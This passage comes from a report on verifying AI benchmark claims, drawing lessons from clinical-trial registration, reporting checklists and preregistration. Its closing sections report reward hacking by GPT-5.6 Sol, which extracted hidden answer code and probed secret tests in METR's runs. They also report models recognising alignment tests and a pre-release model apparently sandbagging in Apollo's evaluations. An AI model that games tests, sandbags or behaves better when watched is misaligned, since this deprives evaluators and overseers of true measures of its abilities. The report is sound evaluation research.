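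Two explanations were harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop. More than half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. But among trials that counted such events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, by a rough count from the paper's list of trials.

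The same list weakens the case for registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its registry entry came before its publication. But 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers can't have registered them there before starting. Registration could still have constrained the researchers if they named their outcomes before seeing the results, but the paper doesn't establish that they did. The drop is also weak evidence about the effect of the journals' condition, because 13 of the later trials had been published by the end of 2004.

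### Results just past the significance threshold

Decker and Ottaviani compared trials registered on time with trials from the same period registered late. They used 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials, 3,604 of them registered on or before the start date and 1,206 afterward.

If researchers report everything they planned to, results with a p-value of 0.049 should be about as common as results with 0.051. A sudden jump at 0.05 suggests that some researchers tried several analyses until one was significant (*p-hacking*) or left out results that fell just short. Among the late-registered trials, results were 54% more common just below 0.05 than just above it, while the trials registered on time had no significant jump.

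Two other findings support this interpretation. Neither group had a jump in secondary outcomes, which matter less to a trial's success. And most of the jump came from trials with long delays, whose researchers had more time to look at the data.

Decker and Ottaviani then looked only at results close to the significance threshold, with p-values between about 0.03 and 0.08. In this range, 63% of the results from late-registered trials were significant, compared with 55% for trials registered on time. The gap remained after they adjusted for features such as blinding and trial size. When they compared only trials with the same sponsor, the gap was 10 to 12 percentage points.

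This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because both groups of trials ran in the same years, under similar standards of care. Comparing trials from the same sponsor also makes it less likely that the gap arose because careful companies both register on time and report honestly, though differences between teams within a company could still explain it. The same-sponsor result also depends heavily on the range of p-values examined. With a somewhat wider range, the gap shrank to between 1.7 and 3.5 points, and with a narrower one it vanished or reversed. None of those estimates was statistically significant. Wider ranges pick up differences unrelated to manipulation, and narrower ones contain few results, but a firm finding would depend less on the choice of range.

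The sample is also unusual, because only 9.5% of the 50,730 trials that met the study's other criteria had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome, and these tended to be larger and better designed. The test also misses some kinds of misreporting. If researchers replace a failed primary outcome with one whose p-value is 0.001, the new result is too far from the threshold to add to the jump. That may be why trials registered on time pass this test even though audits find changed primary outcomes in about a third of registered trials.

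### The advantage of sponsored drugs

Oostrom studied whether registration reduced the advantage drugs have in trials sponsored by their makers. The data cover 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, in which different funders often compared the same two drugs. For example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

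Across all the trials, a drug's measured advantage over the comparison treatment was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, about half of the average advantage of 0.35. Differences in doses, patients and trial length did not explain the gap. Oostrom attributes most of it to publication bias, since companies were more likely to publish the trials in which their drug did well.

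The gap was much smaller after the journals' condition took effect, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones:

| Published trials | Extra advantage of a sponsored drug (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not registered | 0.19 |
| Registered | 0.00 |

The drop after 2005 is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.29, so the advantage may have barely changed or may have disappeared. The difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the looser 10% level, partly because just 12% of the treatment groups in the sample came from registered trials.

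Oostrom's comparison is stronger than Kaplan and Irvin's because it tracks the gap between sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs. Improvements in ordinary care or harder-to-treat patients should have affected both kinds of trial about equally, leaving the gap unchanged. A change that affected only companies is harder to rule out. Oostrom points out that the 2007 law and a general move toward openness overlapped with the journals' condition, and that the gap kept shrinking after 2007. Lawsuits like those over paroxetine and gabapentin may also have made companies more careful.

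Registration can reduce publication bias even though it doesn't oblige anyone to publish, because a registry entry makes an unpublished trial visible. Oostrom found results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. In 1843, long before trial registries, the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote that "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces" (quoted in Ottaviani, 2024, *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*).

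But a 2015 working paper by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, cited by Decker and Ottaviani, found no evidence that the journals' registration requirements had reduced publication bias. Oostrom's result supports registration but isn't conclusive, especially outside psychiatry.

### The duty to post results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 makes posting results a legal duty, even for trials that nobody tries to publish, which the journals' condition does not affect. The sponsor or lead researcher of a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must then post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of the primary completion date, when the last patient has the final examination for a primary outcome. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated products with a link to the United States, but not the earliest safety trials.

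The duty had little force at first. The detailed regulations did not require compliance until April 18, 2017, nearly ten years after the law. Decker and Ottaviani still described compliance as poor in 2023, citing Anderson and colleagues (2015) and DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), among others. Of the phase II and III drug trials they studied, 43.5% had posted results.

The newest US figure looks better. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them and past the deadline, so about 70% had submitted some. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a law firm's summary, notes that the agency did not say which years it had examined.

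The rise from 43.5% to 70% doesn't show how much compliance improved, because the two figures count different things. Decker and Ottaviani probably counted many trials that the law doesn't cover, while the FDA tried to count only those it does. The FDA also included results that arrived years late. Compliance may well have improved, and Ottaviani thought in 2024 that it was improving slightly. But without counts of the same kind of trial from before and after 2017, nobody can say how much the regulations contributed.

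The European Union imposes a similar duty. Article 37 of its clinical trials regulation requires sponsors to submit a scientific summary of the results and another for lay readers, and national regulators enforce it. Sponsors posted only 48% of results within the legal time limit, according to *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), a report on new enforcement measures by the European Medicines Agency. In a letter to the French regulator, the campaign group Formindep (2026) cited an academic study of 25 trials under the regulator's supervision whose results were due on the EU register by November 2025. The results of 17 were missing. The French sample is small, and the 48% counts only results that arrived on time, so neither figure shows that Europe is doing worse than the United States.

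### Trackers, letters and fines

Researchers at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built a public tracker because the FDA did not publish one. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists individual trials with their sponsors, completion dates and days overdue. It also ranks sponsors and shows the fines the US government could have imposed next to those it has claimed. The institute was still updating the tracker weekly in November 2026.

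A tracker like this lets people see missed deadlines without a lawsuit or a leak. Universities and companies can also use it to find their own late trials. Its effect is hard to measure, though, because it generally covers US trials subject to the reporting duty, so there is no similar group of untracked trials to compare them with.

The FDA also has the power to fine. Under a procedure that Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes, the agency:

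1. sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and allows 30 days for a correction;
2. reviews the registry again and, if the data are still missing, publishes a notice of noncompliance with another 30-day deadline;
3. decides whether to seek a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day.

A sponsor that reports a year after the second deadline could therefore be fined about $3.7 million. That is roughly a tenth of the average cost of a late-stage trial, which Oostrom puts at $35 million, so the maximum fine is large enough to matter to most sponsors.

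But the agency has barely used this power. It issued its first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Decker and Ottaviani report that it had issued four by April 2023, and that none had led to a fine. In an undated paper, the campaign group UAEM counts five notices and no fines. In 2026, RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results* reported that the FDA's page listed no fines from the previous five years.

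On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried a milder approach. Before taking any formal step, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials, and asked for voluntary compliance. More warnings followed. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. In a letter to Duchesnay about a trial of the nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents, the FDA cited "potential noncompliance" and asked the company to check its records.

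The FDA could have tested whether the reminders worked by contacting a random half of the sponsors in March and the other half six months later, then comparing how many in each group posted results in between. With a single mailing, any increase could also be due to the publicity or to results that sponsors were already preparing to post.

### Comparing the rules

The rules differ in who applies them and what happens to someone who ignores them. The evidence for them is uneven:

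| Feature | Example | What went with it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of publication | Journals' rule of 2005 | More timely registration, and a smaller advantage for sponsored drugs | Moderate: Oostrom compares the same drugs, but the 2007 law overlaps |
| Legal duty | US law of 2007 and its 2017 regulations; EU regulation | Results for about 70% of the US trials very likely covered; 48% on time in Europe | Weak: no matching figures from before the duty |
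| Visible tracker | Oxford's list of late US trials | Unknown | None: no similar untracked trials |
| Penalty in use | No US fines by spring 2026 | Unknown | None: nobody has tried it |

The journals' condition has the best support. It would plausibly work because researchers need an editor to accept their article, and the editor can check for a registry entry first. A regulator, by contrast, has to find the missing results, establish that the law covers the trial and open a case. But editors still have to apply the condition, and some journals have published trials that broke it.

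A legal duty to post results covers the trials that companies would prefer to leave unpublished. According to Oostrom, those trials are the main source of the sponsors' advantage, so a condition of publication can't replace the legal duty.

A leaderboard is the closest equivalent of a journal for benchmark scores. A developer can announce any score on its own website, but the leaderboard's owner can refuse to list a score that comes without the harness or the number of attempts. Such a requirement would not apply to scores that a developer never announces, just as the journals' condition doesn't apply to unpublished trials.

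The American record shows how sponsors respond to large fines they have little reason to expect, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general, although it is sometimes used that way. Many sponsors ignore the law. If a sponsor thinks the chance of a $3.7 million fine is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $3,700, probably less than the cost of preparing the results.

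## Tests of checklists and preregistration

Journals have tested reporting checklists by assigning them at random, but nobody has tested trial registration rules that way. The checklist results matter for benchmark claims because a checklist is probably the easiest standard to introduce, since someone only has to write down what a report should contain and ask developers to comply.

### CONSORT and its 2025 revision

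CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996. Its latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has a checklist of 30 items and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis. To update the checklist, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other researchers, and discussed the answers with 30 experts, then added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one.

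A new section on open science requires researchers to report the registration number and date, the location of the protocol and analysis plan, the availability of data and code, and the authors' conflicts of interest. Another item requires them to define each outcome precisely, including the time point, so "blood pressure" alone would fail. They must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes and analyses.

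CONSORT covers what a report contains, not how good the trial was. STREAM, its closest equivalent for AI model reports, has the same limit.

### Journals that endorse the checklist

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five differences were statistically significant.

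The largest significant difference for a single item was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Articles in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). For example, if 30% of articles in other journals did so, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would.

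This is weak evidence that endorsement caused the improvement. Endorsing journals may have had more statisticians on staff, or authors who would have written fuller reports anyway. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that differences in editorial policy could explain the results, and disclose that three of the five researchers led the CONSORT group. A journal also counted as an endorser if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, was listed as an endorser but never required compliance.

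### Randomised trials of enforcement

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which manuscripts get the checklist. The most intensive trial took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal in Barcelona. An earlier trial there, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), had found no benefit from merely suggesting checklists to reviewers.

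In a later trial, reported in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomly assigned 92 papers to ordinary peer review, with or without an extra review. For the extra review, a senior statistician checked the paper against the relevant reporting guideline and told its authors what was missing, which took a little over an hour per paper. Evaluators who did not know which papers had received the extra review then rated the papers on a five-point scale.

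The extra review improved quality by 0.25 points, but the 95% interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero. With the extra review, 43% of papers improved, compared with 20% without it, a statistically significant difference. The extra review probably helped a little, but the trial does not prove it. A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the two trials and found no clear benefit.

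Authors followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than the checklist-based ones, perhaps because some gaps can't be fixed once a study is finished. Researchers can't explain how they calculated their sample size if they never did so. Cobo and colleagues therefore recommend that authors know the requirements before starting a study. Similarly, a developer that doesn't record the number of attempts during a benchmark run may be unable to report it afterward.

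*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested giving the checklist directly to authors at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not ask for a completed checklist. The journals sent authors who were revising manuscripts to a website, which randomly gave some a checklist tailored to their type of trial and the rest only a tool for drawing the patient flow diagram.

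The researchers had hoped for a gain of 15 percentage points in the share of key items reported, but found a gain of 4. They excluded 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because these did not report randomised trials. The sample was therefore smaller than planned, but the 95% interval (−2 to 10 points) still rules out a 15-point gain.

The largest trial, IICARus, tested ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal told authors in one group to complete the checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

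The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and none in either group met all 38 parts of the guideline. Meeting every part is demanding, but compliance with individual parts barely improved either. The only significant gain was in descriptions of the animals' living conditions, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. More than 90% of authors in the checklist group returned the form, yet their median paper complied with less than 40% of the guideline. The request also added about three days to the time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

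*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two newer trials in which journals emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. One trial covered reports of trial results and the other covered trial protocols. Neither found a clear improvement in completeness of reporting.

| Trial | What the journal added | Papers analysed | With it | Without it |
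|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo and colleagues | Extra review by a statistician | 92 | 43% of papers improved | 20% |
| Hopewell and colleagues (WebCONSORT) | Tailored checklist for authors | 197 | 51% of key items reported | 47% |
| Hair and colleagues (IICARus) | Compulsory checklist that nobody verified | 672 | 39.5% of items met (median) | 36.8% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial results | Email to peer reviewers | 243 | 69.3% of ten items reported | 66.6% |
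| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Email to peer reviewers | 178 | 46.1% of ten items reported | 45.6% |

In most of these trials, nobody had to make sure that authors complied, so the results do not show that checklists are useless. The best evidence of an overall improvement, though inconclusive, comes from the trial in which an expert checked each paper against the guideline. Hair and colleagues also cite a study of ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved relative to other journals after the publisher made a checklist compulsory. That study was not randomised, but it suggests that a stricter policy may work better than a request.

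Some items are also too vague to enforce. In the IICARus trial, trained assessors nearly always agreed on whether a paper's title named the animal species, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether the paper specified its unit of analysis. An AI checklist would have the same problem with an item such as "adequate elicitation", whereas "number of attempts per task" leaves little to interpret.

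NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors fill it in themselves, answering questions about code, data and how they ran their experiments. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) argues that checklists have limited effect because they rely on self-reporting. The medical trials support this. A submission form can automatically reject an empty field, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true.

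### Preregistration in psychology and economics

Researchers report what they did in a checklist and what they intend to do in a preregistration. Psychologists adopted preregistration after finding that many of their results did not replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

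With ordinary preregistration, a journal sees the results before deciding whether to publish. With a *Registered Report*, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers judge these before anyone has results. If the plan is good, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study however it turns out. More than 350 journals have adopted the format, according to PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a report on a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society in London.

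Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that Registered Reports in psychology had positive results less often than ordinary articles. Vaccaro cites this as early evidence that the reforms are working. The format may stop researchers from hiding failures, but the difference could also arise if researchers use the format for different kinds of studies.

Suppose that every study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, and that everyone reports honestly. If researchers use ordinary articles for ideas that are right 70% of the time and Registered Reports for riskier ideas that are right 30% of the time, 64.5% of the results in ordinary articles will be positive, compared with 30.5% in Registered Reports. This gap of 34 percentage points would arise without any selective reporting.

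There are reasons to expect this kind of sorting. Scheel pointed out at the workshop that the most prestigious journals do not offer Registered Reports. A researcher who expects a spectacular result may therefore prefer an ordinary submission, while one who expects a dull result gains more from early acceptance. Van den Akker and colleagues, who compared preregistered psychology studies with others, warn that researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't. Some of the difference probably comes from the format itself, since a journal that has already accepted a study can't reject it for a null result, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

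Researchers who preregister a plan don't always follow it. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. As PLOS Blogs reports, only three had followed their plans completely or disclosed every departure. Fourteen included analyses that were not in the plan, and three of those disclosed this. Five left out planned analyses, and two of those acknowledged or explained the omission. Some of the other departures were trivial or debatable, so the total of 24 studies with undisclosed changes overstates the problem, but preregistration is meant to reveal unplanned and missing analyses.

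The level of detail seems to matter too. Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in randomised economics trials. According to PLOS Blogs, they found no difference between preregistered and unregistered trials, but less p-hacking in trials with a full analysis plan. A short preregistration may leave researchers free to try several analyses, as a vague registry entry does in medicine. Selection could also contribute, because economists who write detailed plans may be more careful.

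If the same is true of benchmarks, a plan that names only the model and the benchmark would achieve very little.

### Preregistration for AI experiments

The audit of benchmark records in *Evaluation Cards* found none with a link to a preregistration, but there are now detailed proposals for how to preregister. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure for planning an AI evaluation. The evaluator defines the goals, designs the test, writes a project plan and registers it before the test begins. The final report explains any departures from the registered plan.

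The procedure is mainly for small and medium-sized teams that build on existing models, though Carro and colleagues also want large developers to use it. They complain that developers rarely say in recent model reports why they chose certain benchmarks or whether they ran others. They apply the procedure to six cases, which help show that it is usable but not that it reduces selective reporting. Testing that would require a comparison with similar evaluations that did not use the procedure.

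Vaccaro discusses experiments that treat AI agents like human participants, for example by having them play economic games. The paper lists the experimenter's choices, including the model, exact prompt, temperature, number of retries and treatment of refusals. An experimenter can change any of these within seconds and report only the combination that worked.

Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and others showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence of a general pattern.

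Researchers use Vaccaro's registration form to report the exact model version, full prompts, limits on tokens and retries, and rules for excluding replies. If another model grades the answers, they also report its version and prompt. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list them all in advance and report every result.

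Horton and colleagues (2023) objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies persuasively that low cost makes it easier to search for a desired result. Others can rerun the published version of a cheap experiment, but they learn nothing from a successful rerun about the versions the researcher discarded.

Vaccaro is less convincing in saying that fixed questions and scoring make ordinary benchmarks inflexible. An agent benchmark leaves open the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and these can change a score by tens of points. The claim may hold for a simple multiple-choice test.

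A researcher can also run an experiment first and register it afterward. Vaccaro asks researchers to confirm on the form that they have not started collecting data, which discourages lying but does not prevent it.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, avoid this problem by registering a test on a model that does not exist yet. Their protocol is for studies that use a language model as a measuring tool, for instance to label documents. The researcher:

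1. settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models;
2. registers them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible;
3. waits for the first eligible model to come out;
4. runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score.

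Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so a model that chose it much more often would suggest a diet effect that didn't exist.

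The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a false finding | At least 3% labelled as AI | Second day chosen in at least 53% of pairs |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| False findings that disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

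The protocol would thus have blocked about 73% of the false findings. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the release of the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

The 73% figure calls for some caution because the threshold for the food diaries was low. A model choosing days at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 false findings may therefore have been due to chance, and would probably have disappeared on the next model even without any tuning.

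The full results help distinguish tuning from chance. In the diary task, 24% of all valid combinations crossed the threshold. Combinations that had worked on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so knowing what had worked before gave almost no advantage. In the peer-review task, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over.

A dishonest researcher might pick the combination with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often on earlier models. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of cases under either strategy. It also detected real effects in the diary task about as well as repeating the test on the same model did. However, the protocol requires waiting for a new model, which would have taken a median of about 10 days during the study.

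Using a newer model without registering first would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding with at least one combination, and a researcher free to search through combinations could have found it.

The protocol is harder to apply to a developer's benchmark claims. A company has its own model for some time before release, so it could tune the test to that model and register just before the launch. An outside evaluator has less of this problem, since it could register the harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, then run the test on each developer's next model. Neither task in the experiment was a benchmark, though, so nobody knows how much this would change published scores.

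### Changing a registered plan

A fixed plan can also be wrong for a new model. The model may need a larger token budget or a harness that keeps its earlier reasoning, and a test designed for its predecessor may be too easy to show any progress. If an evaluator had to follow an outdated plan, the score would comply with the preregistration but be uninformative.

Preregistration allows researchers to change their plans. Under the CONSORT 2025 statement, researchers should report and explain important changes. Carro and colleagues write that plans are "not carved in stone", and their procedure allows an evaluator to return to an earlier stage. Vaccaro also accepts departures that researchers disclose and justify. A plan can also specify changes in advance. One of Vaccaro's examples is a rule to switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot test exceeds 90%.

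What matters is whether the evaluator had seen any scores before making a change. Suppose a developer keeps this public log for an invented model:

| Date | Entry | Scored runs so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Model A will have one attempt at each of 500 tasks, in harness 2.1, with 10 million tokens per task. | 0 |
| March 20 | We will use harness 2.2, because 2.1 cuts off long replies. | 0 |
| April 2 | We are raising the budget to 30 million tokens, because the score was still rising at 10 million. | 2 |

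If the log is accurate, the new harness can't be a response to a disappointing score on the benchmark. The larger budget might be, even though there is a good reason for it. The developer should therefore also publish the score at 10 million tokens, so that readers can see how much the larger budget added. Developers can usually afford to run a benchmark at both budgets, while a drug company can't repeat a whole trial to find out what its original plan would have shown.

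Someone still has to compare the final report with the log. The psychologists in Claesen and colleagues' sample were also free to explain their changes, but most did not.

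## What independent evaluators can verify

Readers of a developer's log have to trust that it is complete. Outside evaluators can check some of a developer's claims for them, in four main ways:

- rerunning a public benchmark on the model;
- running a held-out test that the developer has not seen;
- reading the transcripts of a run, which record what the model wrote and did;
- inspecting the developer's records, such as its training data and the results of earlier runs.

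Each check can rule out some of the rival explanations of a high score:

| Check | Contamination | Generous elicitation | Selection | Faulty scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rerun | No: the model recalls the same answers | Yes, if the evaluator uses a documented, ordinary set-up | Partly: removes lucky runs but not lucky tasks | No, if the grader is the same |
| Held-out test | Mostly: leaked items, but not training on similar tasks | Yes, on the same condition | Partly: removes lucky tasks too | No: private questions can have wrong answers |
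| Transcripts | Partly: can reveal answers the model looked up | Partly: show the tools and effort in that run | No | Mostly |
| Records | Yes, if the search catches near-copies | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | Only if they include transcripts |

Only the developer's records cover the training data and unreported runs. If a company announced only its best eight results out of twenty, outsiders could confirm all eight without learning about the other twelve.

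### Rerunning a public benchmark

Evaluators who rerun simple tests often reproduce the developer's scores, as Epoch AI did on GPQA. But published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, also a simple test, differ by almost 15 points, and Epoch AI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was less than half of OpenAI's.

Two fair runs rarely match exactly. Suppose a model always gets 80% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right, has an even chance on another 10% and always fails the rest. Two single runs will score within about 3 points of each other 95% of the time. If the developer and the evaluator each average 16 runs, the margin falls below 1 point. A gap of 10 points must then have another cause, which the evaluator can identify only if the developer has published its settings.

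Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that memorized the answers will do equally well for both testers.

### Running a held-out test

SecureBio explains in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it guards its tests against contamination. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. It adds *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find. Developers get only overall results, without solutions, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

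In July 2026, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled a similar program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using *sequestered* data, meaning data that the tester withholds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A good result on NIST's data would be evidence of real ability in those areas, but it wouldn't confirm a developer's score on a different benchmark.

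A held-out test may stop being secret the first time somebody uses it. Most evaluators reach a closed model through the developer's API, an online connection to the company's servers, which gives the developer the questions in plain text, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out. SecureBio's contracts forbid developers from training on its tests, but the developers can still see the questions. If the developer handed over the model instead, the evaluator could copy it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

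In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test designed to solve this problem. AVERI, a new auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. The model processed the prompts inside *enclaves*, sealed-off parts of a computer that hide data even from the machine's operator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

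Running tests in enclaves is a promising way to prevent leaks, but the trial used Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so the method still needs to be tried on a flagship model with long agent tasks. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so outsiders have to trust the hardware's protection. A developer that can't see the questions can't point out faulty ones, so the evaluator has to check the grading more carefully.

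### Reading transcripts for reward hacking

Transcripts are the best check on scoring because a reviewer can see how the model got each answer. METR uses them to estimate time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR:

1. chooses a harness and fixes obvious problems using a small set of practice tasks;
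2. runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all;
3. flags possible reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks;
4. has several people review the flagged runs and settle the scores;
5. fits a curve to the success rates on shorter and longer tasks.

This kind of review cut GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. An estimate can change this much because it probably depends on results on a fairly small number of long tasks.

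The review made an even bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

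| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. An evaluator who relied on automatic scoring would have reported the largest figure.

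METR usually counts every attempt to cheat as a failure, which can also give misleading results. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better, though it takes time. Reviewers may also miss some cheating because they focus on flagged runs.

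METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so even an outside evaluation can depend on the developer's own results.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The main worry is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly, for example because it expects a high score to delay its release. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless, but it can't explain a high score.

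Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's tests of models for deception, sandbagging and sabotage. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50%. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, according to OpenAI's system card. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. In some samples, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". The figure was 0% in the version that gave the model no reason to do badly.

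The 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it generally does, or because it recognised a test of honesty, and the score alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Across all of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, 22.1% of samples showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

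These figures concern tests of deception, so they are weak evidence about ordinary benchmark scores. A model can easily detect that a list of science questions is a test, but that doesn't help it find the answers. Detecting the test matters more when an evaluator measures behaviour, such as how often a model cheats, because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo has found apparent sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models are not always good at sandbagging, though. The trade publication Forkast reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the evaluation.

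A model may have been suspicious even if its transcript shows few signs of it, since it may not write down everything that influences its answers. METR similarly worries that future models may show less misbehavior only because they have learned to evade detection.

### Inspecting a developer's records

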